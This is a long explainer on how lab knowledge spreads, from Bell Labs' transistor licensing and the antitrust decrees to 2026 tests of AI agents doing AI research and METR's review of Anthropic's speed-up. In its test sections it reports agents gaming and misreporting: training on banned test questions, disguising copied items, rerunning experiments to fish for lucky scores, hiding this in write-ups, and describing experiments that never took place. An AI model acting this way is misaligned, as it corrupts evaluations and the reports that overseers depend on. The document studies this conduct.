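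AT&T had two reasons to license the transistor generously. The government had sued in 1949 to break it up, and its managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. Bell's engineers also hoped that other firms would improve the transistor in ways the telephone network could use. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953 and soon had a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Centralab sent its employee Jack Kilby to Bell's course, and he later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

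Nagler and colleagues compared 72 transistor patents with patents from the same year and field that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. After the 1952 symposium, other companies cited the transistor patents about 135% more than the comparison group. Attendees responded most strongly relative to their number, but most of the extra citations came from inventors who had not attended. In 1956 a legal settlement cut Bell's royalties on these patents to zero, and citations rose no further, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than price.

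The sample is small, and no ordinary patent is a fair match for the transistor. Nagler and colleagues tried other comparisons and got similar results, but they can't say whether licensing led to additional inventions or only sped up ones that would have happened anyway.

Bell's employees also took its know-how to other firms. Gordon Teal, who had found a way to improve transistors, went to Texas Instruments, then a small firm. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left in 1956 to start Shockley Semiconductor in California with money from Beckman Instruments. A year later eight of his employees left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, where Robert Noyce developed a practical version of the integrated circuit. Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, and other Fairchild employees started AMD the following year.

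Moore directly linked these departures to Bell's liberal licensing. His account makes sense, because departing staff took their skills with them and a licence made it legal to use those skills. Shockley's firm would have had much less to offer if AT&T had refused to license anyone. AT&T also had less to lose than most employers, since it didn't sell radios or computer chips to the public.

### The 1956 consent decree

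The government's lawsuit ended in a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. Prosecutors had wanted to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment, and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for weapons research, lobbied against the breakup. Under the decree of 24 January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who asked, apart from three large companies that already had exchange agreements. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents in force.

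Investors thought these terms were mild. AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, as settlement talks began.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses the decree as a natural experiment. It compares 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that other companies owned, matched on year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. To measure follow-on invention, it counts how often other companies cited each group in new patents.

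Citations of the two groups of patents followed the same trend from 1949 to 1954. In 1955, when the industry already expected the settlement, citations of Bell's patents rose above the other group's and stayed higher until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over those years the average Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 it would have received without the decree. Across all 7,820 patents, that was roughly 1,000 extra citations.

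Most of the increase came from individual inventors and young, small companies, which raised their citations by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales and preferred to exchange patents, but start-ups had few to offer.

Two checks make the result more convincing. The three companies with exchange agreements, and a fourth that shared patents with Bell, accounted for 12% of all citations of Bell's patents, and their behaviour did not change. Citations by former Bell employees and their co-inventors fell slightly, so the whole increase came from inventors with no connection to Bell. Former insiders apparently already had easier access to Bell's technology, and the decree extended that access to outsiders.

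Watzinger and colleagues also found 25% more patents in narrow fields that contained a Bell patent than in neighbouring fields without one. This estimate is less reliable because the gap began to open in 1953, before companies could have known about the decree. The transistor licences and the general growth of electronics may explain part of the gap.

The decree did almost nothing for telephone equipment, the industry the government had wanted to open. About 42% of the freed patents were in that field, but nearly all the extra citations came from fields unrelated to it. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, which had over 90% of the market, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could now use Bell's patents but had nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues considered whether telecommunications had run out of good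 ideas, and found no sign of it in Bell's own patenting. The percentages come from their working paper. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

The ban on other businesses may have mattered as much as the free licences. Bell had patents in dozens of industries where it sold nothing, and the decree barred it from entering them. Gilbert (2019) notes that some people credit the decree with the success of Unix, the operating system that Bell Labs created in 1969.

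### The break-up of 1984 and the Xerox licences

The government sued AT&T again in 1974 for much the same behaviour. AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984. These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks, and they could buy equipment from anyone. By 1986 they and AT&T bought 58% of their equipment from Western Electric, down from 92% in 1982. The number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

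*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's technologies, an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). The patents also covered a wider range of approaches. AT&T and its successors filed about 24% fewer patents than expected from a comparison group of companies, but their number of important patents did not fall. Because telephone technology was changing quickly in the 1980s, some of the growth might have happened anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer found similar results for the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to keep out rival refiners. Patenting in oil technologies rose by 15%.

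The Xerox case lies between the two AT&T cases. Xerox held more than 2,000 patents on plain-paper copiers, refused to license them and was the only seller throughout the 1960s. The Federal Trade Commission charged it with illegal monopoly in 1972, and in 1975 Xerox agreed to license all its copier patents. Mamrak (2023) studied 2,210 narrow technology fields, comparing each of the 313 that contained at least one licensed patent with others in the same broad class.

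Patenting in copier technology rose after 1975 by about 160 applications a year, or 1.4%, according to ProMarket. That is a small increase, though Mamrak calls it economically meaningful. Japanese firms, which began to develop smaller desktop copiers, accounted for much of the increase. *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, the journal version of the study, treats patents as the main barrier to entering the copier business. CRA's *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case*, from the consultancy where Mamrak works, gives this as one reason licences helped in the copier industry but not in telecommunications. The Japanese companies were also well placed to use the technology.

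| Government action | What outsiders gained | Their response | The company's own patenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | Free use of existing patents, but no access to telephone customers | Citations of Bell patents up 17%, almost none of it in telecommunications | Slightly below forecast |
| Xerox, 1975 | Licences for copier patents, in a market they could enter | About 1.4% more patents in copier technology | Modest fall |
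| AT&T, 1984 | Access to local networks and their customers | 19% more patents in Bell's technologies | Down 24%, but no fall in important patents |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three cases. The table does suggest that freeing patents helps where patents are the obstacle, and that in other cases newcomers need access to whatever the incumbent controls.

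Works in Progress raises a serious objection to court-ordered openings. It argues that freeing patents will always produce a burst of follow-on work, but also leads companies to expect that they may lose their next big invention, and that a smaller company captures less of the benefit of basic research. AT&T paid Claude Shannon to do pure mathematics because almost any advance in communications would help it somewhere. The evidence from Bell doesn't settle the matter. Its research staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965 despite the decree, but regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its costs, so it had little reason to cut back. The study of the break-up mostly covers the years to 1990, which may be too early to show the loss of research that takes decades to yield benefits.

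### What automated research would change

Frank Neffke, who worked on Hartog's study of early patents, sees a revival of the corporate laboratory in companies such as Google. In the Harvard Gazette's *Industrial research labs powered the golden age of U.S. innovation*, he compares them with Bell Labs because industry, rather than universities, now produces the important breakthroughs in AI. But automation would change how inventions leave the laboratory.

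| Way out | Earlier example | With automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | Shockley and Simonyi | Narrower, because agents do not resign |
| The firm licenses and teaches | Transistor symposium | Open if the company wants it |
| Researchers publish | Carothers's papers | Narrower where companies guard their methods |
| Rivals read the patent | Edison's lamp | Nearly closed, because companies seldom patent research code |
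| Rivals study the product | Jobs's visit to PARC | Open for released models, closed for unreleased ones |
| Someone copies the researcher | None | New, because a model is a file |
| A court orders licences | AT&T in 1956, Xerox in 1975 | Weak without an order to disclose methods too |

If Trammell is right that automated researchers won't leave to found rivals, fewer people would carry knowledge out of corporate laboratories as Teal and Shockley did. Some still could, because they would know which problems were worth attacking and which expensive experiments had failed. Shockley had to recruit a staff before he could use what he knew, but someone leaving an AI company could rent agents, as long as the owners of good ones keep selling access. Automation may therefore reduce both the number of founders and the number of colleagues each one needs.

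Copying a model's weights, or trained parameters, has no real precedent. Nobody could copy a researcher like Shockley, and a rival who stole Bell's files in 1950 would still have had to learn how to grow the crystals. Someone who stole the weights of a model that does research would have the researcher as well. The thief would still need a great deal of computing power, and the stolen model would not improve by itself, so it would soon be out of date if the leader were improving quickly. A company can also choose to release a model's weights. This spreads the technology widely, as Bell's licences did, but Bell also taught its licensees how to make transistors, while a company can release weights without explaining how it trained them.

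The 1956 decree was easy to enforce because Congress could print a list of the patents it covered, though Bell apparently delayed some new ones until after the cut-off date, when it could charge for them. Secrets would be harder for a court to open up, because nobody outside a company can list them. An order to share AI research would have to cover code, records of experiments and probably some teaching, since the transistor symposium seems to have helped people use the patents. Automated research might make sharing easier in one respect, because agents work in code and text and can leave a fuller written record than Bell's engineers did, but that record would also be valuable to a thief.

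AI companies have also shared research without a court order. In 2020, Works in Progress reported that Google's 1,700 AI researchers were publishing heavily and that other firms' patents drew on their papers.

The failure of the 1956 decree inside telecommunications is probably the most useful precedent for AI. If a court made a frontier company share its training methods, firms that use AI in medicine or engineering might gain a lot, as electronics makers did from Bell's patents. Rivals at the frontier would gain little unless they could also reach customers and get enough computing power to train a model, so the court would have to open up access to both, in an order closer to the one of 1984. Such an order might also discourage research more than it did at Bell, because no regulator guarantees AI companies a return on their spending.

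## Controlled tests of AI systems as researchers

Stealing a model gives the thief an automated researcher only if the model can do research. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether AI agents can do research by giving them a problem, a budget and a deadline, and comparing their results with people's work. In some tests, a program scores the result, for instance by counting how many questions a newly trained model answers correctly. In others, experts judge what the agents wrote as they would a colleague's work. Both kinds of test help assess the claim that firms can make research routine, which is true only to the extent that a company can give an AI a question and trust its answer.

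### Research that a program can score

Agents did best on weak-to-strong supervision, a safety problem that Anthropic studied in a spring 2026 project. The challenge is to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, just as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to The Decoder, the score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving the four most promising published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with a shared forum and access to a scoring server, took five more days and reached 0.97. Anthropic counted 800 hours of work by the agents, at a cost of about $18,000.

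Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. The comparison with humans is weak, because even at twelve hours a day the two researchers would have worked only about a fifth as long as the agents. But the agents' hours cost $22 each, and a company that wants results has no reason to care whether the comparison was fair. A more important weakness is that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. In an August 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in models, including deception and flattery. Their methods still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and for deception the best one beat ideas from experienced researchers.

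Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested how far 18 models could cut the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set level of accuracy. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and people had cut that to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, or 82% of the reduction people had achieved, after almost nine days on eight chips with no internet access. Anthropic's Opus 5 achieved 54% of that reduction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and the older GPT-5.5 8%.

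Almost all the models found the same good ideas, which resembled published ones, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how they handled random variation between training runs. Two runs with the same recipe give slightly different results, so a small improvement is easy to miss. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run or a bug they had introduced. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. Much of what looks like scientific judgement therefore improved from one model to the next, at least on a problem with a reliable score.

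Agents have done less well at post-training, which turns a model that can only predict text into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a raw model and ten hours on one chip to improve its score on a single test. Across four models and seven tests, the models trained by the best agent, which ran on Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. The raw models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the model to answer in the right format.

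The agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to call software tools correctly 89% of the time. Google's version did so 67% of the time, but Google was trying to make a good all-round assistant.

Many agents also cheated. The rules banned training on the test questions, and a second AI system checked for violations. The checker flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, in 12 of 84 runs. In one, the agent had renamed functions to disguise copied questions. The agent behind the 89% result had trained three of the four raw models on the tool-calling test's questions, apparently because the website that hosts the questions had labelled them as training data. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the raw model's score, so the 89% depends on the checker's accuracy.

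### Inventing a method

Agents did badly on Epoch AI's October 2026 test, which also had a clear score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a model gets feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message, and reviews the attempt with that feedback. Training then pushes the model towards what it would have written if it had had the feedback from the start.

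Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch's comparison of scores after similar training times gave a fairer figure of 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the methods as novel and said little about the existing work they were based on.

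Two newer models fell short even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea can therefore be hard for agents when the idea is new and delicate, even though people usually describe such work as routine.

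### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for chips.

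The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and close to their own first thoughts. But the agents tested those ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the tests failed and reported negative results instead. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by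 adding caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, given one of the two questions, failed in much the same way but spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Anthropic, which reported the contrasting weak-to-strong result, sells the agents it tested. The human reviews are specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, but another team should repeat the test with newer models.

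AI Scientist-v2, a system built by Sakana AI, chose its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote papers with no human help. In 2025, Sakana entered three of the papers for blind review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. The result is weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers at these conferences often disagree. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many cheap papers and report only the successes, although Sakana reported all three.

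Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the output by the standards Epoch staff apply to colleagues. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Epoch had dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and its staff now use AI for that step.

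AI systems fell short in two tests reported in November 2026. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models all missed the target on 25 machine-learning problems that required them to design their own experiments and measures. In the other test, nine agents worked on open questions from American national laboratories, and none of their 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that 114 of the submissions failed an integrity check and that several agents described experiments that never took place.

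### How much of research has become routine

| Test | Human yardstick | Best result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: weak teacher, strong model | Two people in a week: 0.23 | 0.97 | Gain vanished in production |
| Prime Intellect: faster training | Record of 2,600 steps | 2,726 steps | No fundamentally new method |
| Rank and colleagues: post-training | Developers' own versions: 51.1% | 23.2% | Training on test questions |
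| Owen and Bye: inventing a method | Gain from a published method | 15% of that gain | Little new, and misleading reports |
| Kirgis and colleagues: two open questions | Standard of a leading conference | 2 out of 6 | Thin evidence, no change of course |
| Hong and colleagues: Epoch's own work | Standard for employees | 65% of requirements | Poor judgement on open-ended tasks |

The baselines differ too much to rank the tests by difficulty. The weak-to-strong agents had to beat two people working for a week, while Epoch's agents had to match SDPO, a method that researchers had published because it worked. Most human researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time and told to invent something as good would probably fail too.

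The table still suggests, roughly, that agents did best where they could run many cheap trials, combine known ideas and trust the score. Epoch's October test showed that a score alone wasn't enough. Apart from the one workshop paper, no agent met the standard where people had to judge whether the question, the evidence and the conclusion made sense. Agents still have trouble even with engineering, failing 75% of OpenAI's complex coding tasks for running models efficiently, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

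The scorable part of AI research should become routine fastest, because developers can train models on anything they can score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks in bulk so that models can learn from agents' attempts at them. It also lists several systems that have raised scores on PostTrainBench, mostly by giving agents a better way to search for training data or a clearer sequence of steps.

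Some judgement may also be scorable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. But choosing between two proposed ideas is easier than finding a question worth asking. The AI reviewers that Kirgis's agents consulted could also supply the missing score if they reliably recognised good research. Both papers in that study were bad, though, so the reviewers might reject good papers too.

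The evidence on honesty is more mixed than the evidence on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the data contradicted. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check, caught all five. Prime Intellect's monitor found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports, but the company had tightened its rules after earlier agents abused them. Strict checking apparently helps, but it takes people's time. Owen and Bye found that they had to check every result by hand, which cancels some of the savings from automation.

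The claim that firms can turn research into routine therefore holds for a growing part of AI research but not all of it. How much this matters depends on how far AI progress relies on open-ended questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how far it does. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, a few people with good judgment could direct a very large amount of machine work. Such research would not necessarily be confined to the largest firms, though. One attempt at PostTrainBench costs at most about $30 in chip time, and in Prime Intellect's contest Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GPT-5.6 Sol.

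### What the tests leave out

Tests of invention quickly become outdated. Epoch chose a paper that its models had not seen, but by the time it published, newer models had probably learned the answer. Using unpublished papers avoids this problem, but only the few people who know the question well can grade the results. Each review takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Removing internet access is a weaker safeguard, because a model may have read about the winning ideas during training.

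The tests are also short, at ten hours or six days, compared with the months that people spend on a paper. Longer deadlines might not have changed the results much, since many agents stopped early and Opus 4.5 gained little on PostTrainBench after its fifth hour. Small budgets are probably a bigger limitation, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, and most of the experiments cover only a handful of them.

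Most of these tests measure agents working alone, while companies use them alongside people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with agents. METR randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure the gain over unaided researchers.

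Outside testers also work with weaker tools than the companies, which can use a new model internally before releasing it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The limit may partly explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch's October test, although the model still came first in Prime Intellect's test.

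## Measurements from inside AI companies

Outside tests cannot show how much faster an AI company's research has become, because that depends on tools and working habits that only its staff see. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave some account of this, though all three sell the tools whose effects they describe. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that year looking at the evidence.

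### What the companies count

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in June 2026. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged, or accepted into the main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. It also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality.

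Some of the June figures concern judgement, the agents' weak point in the outside tests. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions where a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work so far and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the person or the model had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the person had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The results from the first 129 moments therefore show how often a model could improve on a researcher's bad decision, and a model could get much better at that without being ready to direct a project.

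In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* moved from measuring code to measuring research as a whole. Its main result, which Chan and colleagues cite, is that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own definition of high-level supervision. The page also covers how well people can oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power.

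OpenAI published its own figures the same month. According to Kahn, its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers work. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), gives the ratio as 3.1 and attributes the measurements to internal logs and records of chip use. OpenAI also announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its own goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish.

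The median researcher's $600 a day of agent use comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices used to calculate that figure, so the company that makes the agents has a cost advantage over others that use the same ones.

Google's account, in METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, is vaguer. The report covered February and March. As Chan and colleagues quote it, Google said that staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI told METR that practically every part of the company used AI. These statements show that use is widespread, but they include no figures to compare with next year's.

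### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

The share of code that AI writes, the speed of coding and the speed of AI progress are three different quantities. If engineers had Claude type what they would otherwise have typed themselves, at the same rate, AI's share could reach 80% with no change in output. The share can also rise because agents do extra work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one kind of software error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so it raised AI's share of the code without freeing any researcher's time.

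The share of research work done by agents also needs careful interpretation. If agents took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people took as long as before on the other 74%, the work would be finished about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, if much of the 26% is low-value extra work.

Faster coding speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every finding takes fixed amounts of coding and other work, then instant coding would only double both their findings and the code they need. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers use more code for each finding, or that coding used to take much more than half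 their time. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every model he tried, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Other people at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader of his note suggested instead that faster coding lets teams test more ideas, while good ideas turn up about as often as before. Anthropic has seen something similar. Its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

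Companies can also ask their researchers how much faster they have become. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers, who were comparing Mythos Preview with no AI. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but based this on other evidence.

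Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the speed of progress to the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

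Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which is consistent with Cotra's calculation. But Cotra treats labour and chips as equally important mainly for simplicity. If labour counted for only a third, tripling the pace of discovery would take 27 times as much labour. The calculation is more useful for showing that a company's models could improve only twice as fast even if it wrote eight times as much code and its researchers felt they were working ten times as fast.

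### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate that progress has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and needs their permission to do this kind of work.

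Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the researchers saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

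The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
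| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. The agents in the outside tests did best on such tasks and worst on open-ended questions, so the index probably provides little information about the kind of work that people still lead.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

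METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

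Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says the redactions removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that they also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

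Mowshowitz assumes that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Brinsa objects that a second team could not repeat the work, because Anthropic controlled the evidence, although METR controlled the conclusions.

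The redactions are some evidence on whether the gains from automated research stay with the firm that made them. Anthropic would have little reason to hide the data if it thought its competitors already knew as much. It evidently believes that others could quickly use what it knows about automating research. Part of its lead would then be knowledge that could leak, unlike chips, which a rival would have to buy.

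### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Investors might reward fast progress, but under the company's safety policy, progress at twice the earlier pace crosses a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

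METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended version dated 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than METR's margin of error, so a company that relies on its own estimate has a lot of freedom to decide when it has crossed such a threshold.

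Some of the speed-up METR measured could come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than from automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and the best explanation was the shift to reasoning models. These brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the earlier period in METR's comparison, before October 2025, includes some months before such models existed. Including those months would make the old pace look slower.

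Industry totals can also mislead when the mix of companies changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that growth in the combined revenue of frontier companies sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following one company, but it doesn't cover the others.

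METR's finding is more credible because it was unexpected. According to Mowshowitz, its staff did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The index, the staff reports and the growth in autonomous work are weak measurements, but they also point to faster research at Anthropic. The company produced the data for all three. It seems fairly likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and that AI is part of the reason. The public evidence can't show whether the pace is 1.3 times the old one or three times, a difference that matters a great deal for the models of self-sustaining acceleration.

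### Which indicators are public

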